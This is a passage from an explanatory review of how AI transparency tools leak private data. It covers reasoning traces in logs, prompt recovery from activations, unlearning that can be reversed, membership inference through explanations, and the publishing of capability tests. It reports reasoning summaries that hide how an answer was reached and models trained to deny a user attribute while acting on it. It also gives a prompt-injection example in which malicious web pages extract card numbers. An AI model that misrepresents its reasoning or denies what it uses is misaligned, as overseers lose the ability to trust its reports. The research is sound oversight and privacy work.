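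Removing the blocks is the best of these measures for someone about to publish a log, since it takes little effort and doesn't depend on anyone else. For providers, tying blocks to accounts seems the obvious minimum. Neither measure makes it safe to leave secrets in a block. A model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it, so there is always some chance that it will repeat that reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues describe encrypted traces as never more than "semi-hidden".

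### What the reasoning summaries left out

Recovered traces also offered a rare chance to check reasoning summaries against the reasoning they describe. Panfilov and colleagues used problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition and kept only traces whose recovered length was within 5% of the billed length. That left 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model and a coding agent looked for discrepancies, and the researchers then read every summary alongside its trace.

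In nine of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it, presumably because it remembered the problem. The summary also stated the answer first in eight of these. In the ninth, "Let me verify by computing" became "Let me set up coordinates" in the summary, so a reader could mistake the model's check of a remembered answer for how it found the answer.

Other discrepancies were larger. In one Opus trace, the model tentatively recalled a value for an area, put a question mark after it and then abandoned it. The summary stated that value as fact, then gave the correct one two sentences later. GPT-5.6 Sol solved a problem about pairs of letters by counting 1,920 favourable arrangements out of 10,395, but its summary contained no mathematics, only remarks about presenting the steps clearly. For a problem about a pentagon, Opus began by recalling a known competition question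 and its answer, but the summary described only a calculation.

The researchers suspect the cause is that a cheaper, less capable model writes the summaries. They also found that some OpenAI traces were barely legible, full of fragments and abandoned sentences, though the recovery process may have added some of the noise. A fluent summary of such a trace would hide how hard the original is to follow.

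Panfilov and colleagues give no overall rate of misleading summaries, and 33 traces from one mathematics competition can't show how often they occur. The types of error matter more than the rate. A summary that presents a check as a derivation hides where the conclusion came from, which is often what an overseer wants to know. If the booking assistant chose a "preferred partner" first and then looked for good reviews, a summary with the same fault would describe a fair comparison of restaurants. Sam and colleagues also found passwords in Google's summaries, so a summary can expose a secret even when it omits the evidence an overseer needs.

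### Whether to encrypt traces at all

Panfilov and colleagues see arguments for and against encrypting reasoning traces. Encryption hides any dangerous material in a trace from users. It also makes distillation harder, which was the main aim of the providers' recent changes. But it prevents users from seeing which of their data a log contains, how that data affected the model's actions, and what they would reveal by sharing the log. Beurer-Kellner calls encrypted blocks a vendor-friendly measure that puts users at risk.

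The researchers lean towards openness when they consider safety alone. Today only a few people, mostly inside the companies, can read the reasoning of leading models. If millions of users could read it too, they would see traces from situations that no safety team had thought to test, and they would notice different things because they have different concerns. The researchers call this pluralistic oversight. Beurer-Kellner says other researchers could check long-standing hypotheses about hidden reasoning against real traces for the first time after the paper came out.

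Korbak and colleagues' worry about pressure to make traces look harmless applies here too. As a more limited step, Panfilov and colleagues propose considering an end to encryption for older models that are no longer at the frontier. This would reduce the commercial objection, because rivals would gain less from those models. Users would still gain something, but what they learned about an old model might not hold for its successor.

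Readable traces would not have prevented the leaks in public logs either. Plain text helps a developer who checks her logs, because she can search for the card number and delete it, but one who never checks is somewhat better off with encryption, since a casual reader of the published file sees only random characters. A provider could help both without showing anyone the trace, because it can decrypt the blocks itself. Panfilov and colleagues ask providers to at least disclose when a hidden trace contains personal data. With a notice that a block contained a card number, the developer of the booking assistant would know to remove that block before posting the log.

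## Recovering a user's text from a model's activations

Like the encrypted traces in public logs, activations look meaningless but can let outsiders recover text. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone with a file of activations and the model's weights can often recover users' messages word for word. A developer who would never give an auditor its customers' messages might share such a file without much thought, because it contains only numbers.

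### Why two prompts almost never share an activation

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, two different prompts almost never produce identical activations in a language model. If they did, nobody could tell from the activations which prompt the user had written. This had seemed possible because some steps in a model's processing discard information. Normalisation, for example, rescales a list of numbers and loses the original scale.

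Let r(s; θ) be the activation in the final layer at the last token of prompt s, in a model with parameters θ. After T steps of training, with probability one,

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

for all prompts s and s′ up to the model's maximum length. Mathematicians call such a mapping injective. The theorem has four conditions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, in which the activation at each position depends only on the text up to that point.
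- Its components are real-analytic functions, a strict kind of smoothness that excludes sharp corners and rounding.
- The parameters start at random values from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume, like a thin curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a parameter setting that gives the two prompts different activations, which rules out the first case. Randomly chosen starting parameters therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same activations. The probability is still zero after training, because training can't move a whole region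 of parameters into the zero-volume set.

Someone could still build an exception on purpose, for instance by giving two words the same internal code. As stated, the theorem covers training by gradient descent, but developers usually train large models with a more elaborate method called Adam. The theorem also treats activations as exact numbers, but computers round them. If a model stores its last activation as 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, that activation can take at most 2^65,536 values. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits, so beyond roughly 4,200 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible activations, and some prompts must share an activation.

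Collisions seem to be very rare in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model or layer they tested. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for a collision. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and extended each by one token, trying every token in the vocabulary. For Google's Gemma 3 1B, this gave over 343 billion pairs, again without a collision.

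### How SipIt rebuilds a prompt

The theorem guarantees that only one prompt fits an activation, but not that anyone can find it. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, finds it with the help of the activations at all the earlier positions. It works as follows:

1. Starting at the first position, pick a candidate token and run the model on it.
2. Compare the resulting activation with the recorded one. If they don't match, try another candidate.
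3. When they match, keep the token and move to the next position, with the recovered text in front of each new candidate.

Suppose SipIt has already recovered "I have a peanut" from the booking conversation. It might next try "butter", which produces the wrong activation, and then "allergy", which matches. It never has to recheck "peanut", because later words can't change the activation at that position.

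For a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, SipIt needs at most

100 × 50,000 = 5,000,000 checks.

Guessing a whole 100-token prompt at once would mean choosing among 50,000^100 possibilities, or about 8 × 10^469. SipIt usually needs far fewer than 5 million checks because it uses the model's gradients to try promising tokens first. In tests on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token. At that rate, recovering 100 tokens would take around 10,000 checks.

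On GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model, SipIt exactly recovered all 100 test prompts, 10 of which were random strings. Each prompt had 20 tokens. Recovery took 28 seconds on average, compared with over an hour when the algorithm tried tokens in random order. SipIt also recovered 50 shorter prompts from versions of Mistral and Llama with heavily rounded weights, but that experiment did not test recovery from logged activations that had themselves been rounded.

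Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, later ran SipIt on 100 ten-token prompts of their own and also recovered every one, at 0.65 seconds per token. Their method, which searches the model's internal codes for a suitable point before choosing a token, was slower and less accurate. It recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly, and 97.5% when they let it search longer and check more candidates.

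Its mistakes were mostly in common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. The internal codes for these are close together, so a small error can produce the wrong one. Names, digits and technical terms have codes that are farther from others, and they were nearly always recovered correctly. An imperfect recovery of the booking conversation might therefore garble "of" and "the" but preserve the peanut allergy and the name of the antidepressant. Słowikowski and Majewski suspect that random passwords may be easier to recover than ordinary sentences. An attacker can also check a recovery without the original text, because the mismatch with the recorded activations jumps after the first wrong token.

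### What can stop the recovery

SipIt needs the model's weights and the activations at every position in a known layer. A thief who obtains activations from a closed model can't run SipIt without also obtaining the weights, but anyone can download the weights of an open model.

Releasing fewer activations also helps protect the text. Nobody has yet published an efficient way to recover a whole prompt exactly from its last activation alone. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, trained a decoder to do this on GPT-2, but the decoder got only 7.8% of tokens right and recovered no text in full. A similar decoder that received one activation per token recovered 94% of 32-token texts exactly.

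A developer could also add random noise to activations before storing them. To stop SipIt, the noise has to be larger than half the distance between the two closest candidates at each position. Bell tested 1,536 settings of Gaussian noise on single activations from five models. A setting passed if the model, continuing from the noisy activation, chose the same next token as before at least half the time, and if an attacker who compared the noisy activation with 50,000 other texts ranked the right text first at most half the time. No setting passed, even when Bell lowered the next-token requirement to 20%.

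Noise placed in directions that hardly affect the next token can largely stop a simple attacker, but not one who knows the shape of the noise and can disregard those directions. On Mistral 7B, this noise reduced the simple attacker's success to 7%, compared with 93% to 95% for cruder noise that disturbed the model's predictions about as much. The attacker who knew the noise's shape succeeded every time.

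The decoder that saw one activation per token gave these results on GPT-2 Small:

| Noise added | Texts recovered exactly | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| The same amount in every direction | 22.6% | 95.3% |
| More where the model's predictions are less sensitive | 0% | 1.1% |

Exact recovery is a poor measure of privacy. In the middle row, uniform noise protected most texts from perfect recovery, but the attacker still got 95% of the tokens right, so the texts would be easy to read. The noise in the last row protected the texts almost completely but degraded the model's predictions. In the larger sweep, at every setting that held the attacker to 50% or less, the model chose its original next token less than 20% of the time.

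Bell also tried redesigning the model to predict the next token from a small part of its activation, which leaves more room for noise in the rest. This design met both requirements, but small models built this way typically assigned the correct next token a fifth or less of the probability that an ordinary model did.

Despite these results, noise might work for some audits. Bell measured whether the model itself could continue from a noisy activation, and an auditor with one narrow question might need less information from it. Other protections, such as heavy rounding, remain largely untested.

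### What this means for activation logs

SipIt needs a model's weights and a full set of activations, and a white-box audit gives one person both. If the activations come from real conversations, the auditor can use SipIt to recover the text, even if the developer withheld it. Nikolaou and colleagues call such activations "the prompt in disguise" and argue that they should be subject to the same data-protection duties as the prompt itself.

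They also point out that regulators have not yet dealt with this. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a model's parameters are not personal data, because training turns text into abstract mathematical representations. That argument doesn't cover activations, which a model computes from each user's message.

If the woman in the booking example asks the developer to delete her conversation, deleting the text but keeping the activations would leave a usable copy. Redaction has a similar problem, because even if the developer blacks out the name of her antidepressant and removes the activation at that position, all the later activations still depend on the name. If the name is a single token, an auditor with the weights could try each of the 50,000 possible tokens in the gap and see which one reproduces the activation at the next word. An auditor with a list of common antidepressants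 might need only a few dozen tries. A 16-digit card number would be much harder to guess.

The developer could instead redact the text first, run the model on the redacted version and record those activations, which would contain nothing specific about the antidepressant. But the auditor would then be studying a conversation that never took place, a serious drawback if the question is why the assistant charged the wrong card. For real incidents, it would be better to keep the original activations in a protected environment and let the auditor take away only the findings.

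### Attributes the user never stated

Activations can also reveal something about a user that she never wrote. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to act on a user's gender while denying that they had this information. One version was trained on questions about subjects such as health and lifestyle, with answers suited to a woman, but neither the questions nor the answers stated her gender. Other examples trained the model to deny any knowledge of it. When a user asked "Just between us, what's my gender?", the model replied that it had no information about this.

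The researchers examined the activations behind such denials with several methods, including the logit lens and a sparse autoencoder. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into predictions of the next token, as though the model's processing ended there. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that people can label. In the example they published, both methods gave strong signals of a female user during the denial.

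The researchers acknowledge choosing this example for its clarity. Another technique sometimes produced words for both genders. Still, a small auditor model guessed the user's gender more accurately with information from the logit lens or the sparse autoencoder than with the conversation alone.

The researchers could also find the secret without using activations. They wrote the beginning of a confession, such as "My secret is:", and let the model complete it. Methods of this kind revealed the gender more than 90% of the time, so restricting access to the activations would not have kept it private.

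This experiment shows that a model's denial is poor evidence that it isn't using an inference about the user. An auditor who suspects that the booking assistant treats some diners as depressed therefore has a good reason to look at its activations, even though this could reveal a guess about a diner's health that the diner has never seen. The experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary model infers something about a particular person, because training gave this model a fixed assumption about every user.

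### Tools that put activations into words

The logit lens produces lists of words that an auditor still has to interpret. Newer tools use a language model to write sentences about activations. An activation oracle does this in response to a question. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by the question, and at each placeholder a program changes the oracle's own activation h to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

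where v is the activation under study and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers. The formula scales v to the same length as h before adding it. *Activation Oracles* trained these models on about a million examples. Some had questions about hidden instructions, and some asked whether a statement about a text was true. Many others asked for up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activation, which is in effect practice at recovering text.

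Oracles did better than earlier activation-reading methods on all three of Cywiński and colleagues' secret-keeping tests, including the one about gender. But they often guess wrong, and they aren't trained to express doubt.

Natural language autoencoders need no question. In the version that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic, one copy of a model (the verbaliser) turns an activation h into a short description z. Another copy (the reconstructor) uses only that description to produce an activation AR(z). Training reduces the average squared distance between the two,

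E‖h − AR(z)‖².

A description that leaves out important information should lead to a worse reconstruction. The verbaliser first learns to write summaries, which helps keep its descriptions in readable English.

An autoencoder describes activations without being given a question, so it can reveal things that no auditor thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. One of these prompts mentioned vodka, but the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker even before that word appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in their original languages.

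The autoencoder helped find a real fault by exposing the model's guess about the user's background. Its descriptions can also include a user's gender or job when the conversation implies it, and they sometimes quote the conversation word for word. A developer that stores only the descriptions may therefore still be storing personal data. Anthropic has used autoencoders on real Claude conversations from people who agreed to let it train on their data. In Nissenbaum's terms, that agreement may not cover inspecting what the model inferred about them.

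### When the reader adds its own guesses

A model that describes activations can mix in its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier models of this kind on a target model trained on biographies of invented people. When the people's backgrounds matched common associations with their names, the better of the two identified a person's country from the target's activations 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details between people, so that a name was no longer a clue to the country, its accuracy fell to 3%, which suggests it had been guessing from the names.

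In another experiment, only the reader had learned about a set of imaginary people. It gave the "correct" favourite food 45% of the time, even though the target's activations should have contained nothing about these people. Activation oracles seem to do somewhat better. In a similar test with shuffled details, they answered about 14% of questions correctly for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, so they probably got some information from the activations.

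If a reader describes a user as Russian, the description could come from the inspected model's inference, the user's own words, or the reader's associations with the user's name. An auditor who can't tell which might record a stereotype as a finding about the model or as a fact about the user.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a monitor will learn the truth from a description. Suppose the verbaliser swapped "man" and "woman" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back. The score would stay the same, but anyone who read the descriptions would be misled. It can also be hard to show that a description is wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The model is unlikely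 to have been processing anything about dogs, but the researchers can't rule it out.

Denamganaï also tested autoencoders on real chatbot conversations. An AI judge had to pick out a true account of each conversation from false versions with one or two altered claims. A score of 0% meant the evidence helped no more than evidence from the wrong conversation, and 100% meant a perfect ranking. The judge scored between 92% and 100% when it read the transcript. When it read the autoencoder's descriptions instead, it scored 12% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. It scored 19% with an activation oracle's answers and at most 7% with the logit lens.

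The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, scoring 58% to 74% for Qwen across the monitors. This is awkward for privacy because a description may be specific enough to point to one user's conversation but too unreliable to support a claim about that user.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to themes that recur across several tokens than to single details, and they check important findings with other methods. An auditor could check a finding without using anyone's data by running the booking assistant on two invented diners whose profiles differ only in whether they list an antidepressant. If the reader describes both diners as depressed, the antidepressant can't be the reason.

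## Training data exposed by inspecting a model

Activations can reveal what a user has just typed. Training also leaves traces in a model's weights, and anyone who can download the weights can look for those traces. In September 2025, an independent researcher did this with OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. The results suggested that OpenAI had trained both these models and GPT-5, whose weights are secret, on phrases from Chinese adult websites.

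### Adult phrases in a vocabulary table

OpenAI describes the training data of GPT-OSS only as trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The researcher looked for more detail in the token embeddings. A language model turns each token it reads into a list of numbers, called the token's embedding. GPT-OSS has a table of about 200,000 embeddings, one for each token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts them along with the other weights. The norm of an embedding e is its length,

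‖e‖ = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²).

A token's norm can be a clue to whether it appeared in training. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. If a token never appears, little counteracts the shrinking. In GPT-OSS, 936 tokens had norms of around 2, probably for this reason. Ordinary English tokens such as "code" and "accordingly" had some of the highest norms, at about 245. Among tokens with non-English characters, those with the highest norms (around 200) included Chinese phrases that advertise pornography and lotteries.

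The vocabulary dates back to GPT-4o, so it mainly reflects the text OpenAI used to build it. To find out whether later models had also been trained on the phrases, the researcher asked them to translate 50 of the Chinese tokens and name the language, four times each. A model receives a token as a single unit, without the characters inside it, so it should be able to translate the token only if the token appeared in its training data. Claude 4, included as a check on the questions, always answered correctly. In the 49 published results, GPT-5 was right every time for 18 tokens and wrong every time for 19.

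The correct translations are better evidence that a model has learned a phrase than high norms are, because GPT-OSS-120B was wrong every time for more than half of these high-norm tokens. Norms also depend on the embeddings' starting values, the strength of the weight decay, and whether the model uses the same embedding table for input and output. Separating these effects would require experiments that vary one factor at a time.

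A correct translation doesn't reveal where OpenAI got the phrase either. The phrases also appear on GitHub, in spam projects and in lists of strings for content filters to block. The models tended to do better on tokens with more GitHub search results (a rank correlation of 0.448, where 1 is a perfect match). This is weak evidence for GitHub as the source, since phrases that are common there are probably common elsewhere too.

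The analysis exposed a small part of a trade secret, the make-up of OpenAI's training data, but no personal data. It also showed that releasing one model can help outsiders examine another that the developer has kept closed. Developers could reduce this risk by leaving rare strings out of their vocabularies.

### Showing the training text on purpose

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US research institute, publishes the training data of its OLMo models. Its tool OLMoTrace shows users which parts of an answer appear word for word in that data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMOTRACE*). For OLMo 2 32B, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

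Reading all that text for every search would take far too long. Liu and colleagues instead prepared a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text in the sorted order of the text that follows it. Searching it is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The program opens the list in the middle, checks whether the phrase belongs before or after that point, and discards the other half. About 40 such steps are enough. OLMoTrace then works as follows:

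1. For each position in the answer, find the longest run of tokens starting there that also appears in the training data. Runs can't continue past a full stop or a line break.
2. Multiply together how common each token in a run is, and keep the runs with the lowest results, which tend to be long and unusual. An answer of 458 tokens keeps 23 runs.
3. Fetch up to ten passages from the training data for each run.
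4. Merge overlapping runs, and merge passages from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well they match the user's question and the answer.

In a test on 98 conversations, the first three steps, which need the most computing, took 4.46 seconds on average.

This helps overseers find the source of a fault. The Decoder reports that when one model was wrong about how recent its knowledge was, OLMoTrace led to the fine-tuning examples that contained the error. Liu told VentureBeat that the tool had also revealed bad data from the later stages of OLMo 2's training. By contrast, merely establishing that a phrase had been in GPT-5's training data took repeated questions and some guesswork.

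A match still doesn't prove that a document caused the answer. "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause," Hannaneh Hajishirzi of Ai2 told GeekWire. GPT-4o rated 63.3% of the top-ranked documents relevant. In an example from The AI Economy's *Meet OLMoTrace*, one match for a question about Microsoft's 50th anniversary led to a document about the Soviet Union.

The tool can also display personal data. If the article about the restaurant owner's bankruptcy is in the training set and an answer repeats a phrase from it, OLMoTrace can show up to 500 tokens of the article around that phrase, and often a link to the original page. The second step may even favour matches that contain personal data, because a full name followed by a street address is a long and unusual run of text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make personal data in the training set easier to find, but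 they describe no safeguard against this in the tool itself.

Ai2's precautions apply to the data instead. The web page for *Dolma*, one of its training collections, links to a form for requesting the removal of personal data. That may not help the restaurant owner, because although OLMo 2 uses parts of Dolma, *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists a different collection, DCLM, as the source of the model's general web pages.

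For its next generation of models, Ai2 also screened PDFs before training. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), a Google model read the first page of each document and looked for items such as government ID numbers, login details, and medical or employment information about a specific person. Ai2 then decided which documents to remove, using different rules for different types of document. Checking only the first page keeps the cost down, but it could miss personal information on later pages.

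If Ai2 removed the bankruptcy article from its data tomorrow, the models that had already trained on it would not change.

### Why a refusal doesn't show that a fact is gone

During training, a model adjusts its weights to get better at predicting the next token. General patterns help with most text, but a phone number follows no useful pattern, so the model can predict it reliably only by memorising it. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) lists factors that make memorisation more likely or easier to detect, including repeated passages, unusual sequences, larger models and longer prompts. Researchers have extracted real people's names and contact details from GPT-2.

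Developers can't look up a memorised phone number and delete it as they would an entry in a table. They can train a model to refuse questions about the number, but it may remain in the weights. If a model refuses to discuss a person's bankruptcy, it may never have learned about the bankruptcy, or it may have learned both the fact and the refusal.

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023), Patil, Hase and Bansal tested a more direct approach called model editing, which changes the weights to change one particular answer. They "deleted" facts from GPT-J, an open model, then applied the logit lens to its middle layers to collect 20 candidate answers for each fact. The deleted answer was among the candidates 38% of the time. Rephrasing the question, which requires no access to the weights, recovered the deleted answer 29% of the time.

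Twenty guesses is a lot when the answer is a country, as in one of their examples, but someone whose phone number is on a list of 20 has little privacy left. Patil and colleagues reduced the 38% to 2.4% by also removing the fact from the middle layers, though their defences worked less well against attacks they had not been designed to stop.

Lawyers disagree about whether memorisation alone harms anyone. One view is that it counts as processing personal data and so needs a legal basis. Another compares it to keeping records in a system that nobody has yet broken into. KC and colleagues take a middle position, in which memorisation needs legal justification and the harm grows as the information becomes accessible outside its original setting. When the European Data Protection Board, which advises on EU privacy law, assesses whether a model is anonymous, it considers how likely someone could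 be to extract personal data from it. Experiments that recover deleted facts are therefore relevant to the law even if nobody has attacked the model.

### How unlearning can mark the answer it hides

Machine unlearning is meant to make a model behave as though it had never trained on certain data. Retraining without the data would be the surest method, but it usually costs too much, so developers fine-tune the existing model instead. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested five such methods. They taught a model the birth years, blood types, social insurance numbers and postcodes of 400 invented people, then made it unlearn some of them.

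One unlearning method trains the model to do badly on the answers it should forget while preserving its other behaviour. When Hu and colleagues asked a model trained this way for a postcode, it usually produced nonsense, but the training had pushed the correct characters to exceptionally low probabilities. Suppose a diner's postcode is A1N5W3. A model that had never seen it would probably not give "A" an unusually low probability as the first character. After unlearning, "A" might be the least likely letter. By choosing the least likely letter or digit at each position, Hu and colleagues recovered up to 97% of the "forgotten" postcodes.

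That was their best result, and it required the probabilities of very unlikely characters, which a chatbot doesn't display. But the underlying problem seems to be common. In *Compared to What?* (2026), unlearned models gave the forgotten answers much lower probabilities than models that had never learned the facts did, and this was the only signal that identified every unlearned model.

That study also found that linear probes, a common white-box check, can be misleading. A linear probe is a simple program that learns to read a fact from a model's activations. After some unlearning methods, probes found no more than they did in a model that had never learned the facts. Yet the unlearned models picked up the facts much faster than that model did, so some trace of them had probably remained.

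Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, explain how a fact can stay in a model without affecting its answers. In its last step, the model multiplies its final activation R by a matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same constant c to every score changes nothing:

softmax(WR + c) = softmax(WR).

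If the fact moves the activation in a direction v, and Wv has the same value for every token, then the fact changes the activation without changing the probabilities. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model's activations can contain any amount of information about a fact even when its output contains none.

They tested this with more powerful probes, which write out an answer instead of picking from a list. One question, based on a news article, was what year Elton John had his stag party. After unlearning, Llama 2 7B answered 2004, but a probe on one of its later layers produced the correct year, 2005.

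*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that even linear probes could often recover unlearned facts, which suggests that the results depend on the model and the unlearning method. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), erased knowledge returned after further training, even on unrelated data. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often recovered more than direct ones. Someone who couldn't learn about the owner's bankruptcy by asking directly might learn about it by asking why the owner's previous restaurant closed.

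Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose training the model to defeat probes at several layers at once. After an attacker retrained the models on a few of the forgotten news articles, their model reproduced 61% less of the text than one protected by an earlier defence, but its advantage on questions about the facts was only 19%. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) advises against using internal audits as training targets or as certificates of deletion. This advice is reasonable because a model that has learned to defeat one kind of probe might still be open to another, as Patil and colleagues found with their own defences.

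*From Representation to Readout* (2026) describes earlier work that linked memorised behaviour to particular internal representations, and notes that researchers can strengthen or weaken such representations. A developer could use interpretability tools in this way to suppress a memorised address, and someone who had stolen the weights could use them to extract it.

Checking a deletion also puts privacy at risk. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained their probes on some of the facts the model was supposed to forget. Hu and colleagues' method needs the names of the people and the questions to ask about them, though not the answers. So to verify that a model has forgotten the restaurant owner's bankruptcy, somebody has to keep a record that the model was supposed to forget something about the owner.

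Open training data makes such checks more informative. Researchers working with an OLMo model could count how often each fact appeared in its training data, and Ai2 reports that more frequent facts were harder to erase. A bankruptcy reported in one local newspaper should therefore be easier to erase than one that hundreds of websites covered.

### Explanations that reveal whose record was used

The conflict between transparency and the privacy of training data is older than chatbots. Banks and hospitals use models that sort people into categories, such as high or low risk, and regulators have pressed for explanations of their decisions. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, showed that these explanations can help an attacker work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set, which is called membership inference. The attacker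 already has a copy of the record, but if a hospital trained the model on its own patients, the attacker also learns that the person was a patient there.

Many explanations score each input by its influence on the decision. The score is often the gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if that input changed slightly. Training tends to push the boundary between categories away from the records in the training set, so small changes to one of those records have little effect on the output, and its scores are all close to zero. A record outside the training set is more likely to lie near the boundary, where some inputs have a large effect on the output.

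Shokri and colleagues measured the spread of the numbers φ₁ to φₙ in an explanation, where φ̄ is their average:

Var(φ) = Σ(φᵢ − φ̄)².

If the spread is below a chosen threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training set. With invented figures and a threshold of 1, the calculation looks like this:

| Record | Blood pressure | Age | Weight | Spread | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
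| In the training set | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.02 | member |
| Not in the training set | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.4 | 6.14 | not a member |
| Not in the training set, values capped at 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.61 | member |

Real attacks are less predictable. On artificial data, the spread gave no indication of whether a record was in the training data when records had few inputs. It became more useful as the number of inputs grew, then less useful once there were so many that the model failed to learn.

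Some explanations expose the training records themselves. One method justifies a decision by showing the records that influenced it most, much as OLMoTrace shows users the training text behind a phrase. Ai2 had already published the data OLMoTrace shows, but a hospital using this method would reveal unpublished records. Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost the entire training set for some kinds of data by choosing their queries carefully. Unusual records influence more decisions, so members of minorities were at particular risk of having their records exposed.

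Explanations that average over many slightly altered copies of a record leaked less information. Shokri and colleagues attribute this to the altered copies being unlike real data, which can also make the explanations less faithful to the model. A patient whose data is better protected might therefore get a less accurate explanation of why the model classed her as high risk.

More recent defences appear to preserve more of the explanations' usefulness. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods with a stronger attack that needed only the explanation, not the model's prediction. With default settings, the methods leaked up to 74.9% more information about membership than earlier work had reported. Adding noise, hiding some of the values, or capping extreme ones reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the usefulness of the explanations fell by at most 3.3%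 on average.

In the last row of the table above, capping makes the attacker wrongly take the outsider for a member, but the explanation no longer shows that blood pressure mattered more than age. For unusual people, whose explanations probably contain the most extreme values, the loss could be larger than the 3.3% average. Ben Hmida and colleagues ran their tests on standard collections of small photographs and traffic signs, so a hospital would need to repeat them on medical records before relying on these figures.

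### Personal data and trade secrets

*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), a review of 57 studies, found that explanations can expose personal data and help outsiders copy the model. The evidence and remedies for the two kinds of exposure differ. Researchers have extracted real people's contact details from a language model. The GPT-OSS analysis revealed information about a company's data but not about any individual, while Hu and colleagues used fictional people to demonstrate a risk to individuals.

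Removing names and addresses from the training data would protect the restaurant owner but would not have hidden the adult phrases. Keeping the data secret protects the developer from rivals, but it doesn't stop a model from repeating a phone number. Secrecy also makes it harder for the number's owner to find out that the developer has it.

Liu told The AI Economy that closed developers might hesitate to use OLMoTrace because it would expose their training data. He also suggested that a healthcare company could use it internally on private data. Similarly, a closed developer could search its training data for a person's name at that person's request and tell them only what it found about them. It would have to verify who was asking, since otherwise anyone could look up the restaurant owner.

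## Published tests of dangerous capabilities

Transparency can also endanger people who have never used a model and don't appear in its training data. Developers and government institutes test whether models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They publish the results so that governments, customers and researchers can judge the risk, but anyone who wants to misuse a model can read them too.

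A reader learns more about a test when the publisher releases the method, test items and transcripts as well as the score. If a developer tests the booking assistant against 100 malicious restaurant pages, the score might be that 12 of them obtained a card number. The method covers which safeguards the developer left on and what it counted as a success. The test items are the pages themselves, and the transcripts record what the assistant did with each one. In cybersecurity tests, the transcripts can also include flaws that the model found in real software.

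| Layer | What a reader can check | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Score | How the model compares with other models or with experts | Which models are worth trying to misuse |
| Method | Whether the test was fair and resembled real conditions | Ways to get more out of a model |
| Test items | Whether the questions are sound, and whether another tester gets the same score | Problems that specialists find hard, and perhaps the answers |
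| Transcripts and flaws found | Whether the model really did what the tester reports | Techniques that work |

A publisher can release some parts of a dangerous-capability test without the others. The method is often the safest part to publish alongside the score, since an attacker can usually do little with it. Readers also need it to interpret the score.

### A virology test with private questions

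The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, covers laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. This knowledge is dual-use, meaning it could help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives test results for the language model Beam, says that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and that virology experts developed and reviewed the questions. Of the 279 questions, 172 need images. Experts scored 21.1% on the 107 that use only text. Beam was among the highest-scoring models.

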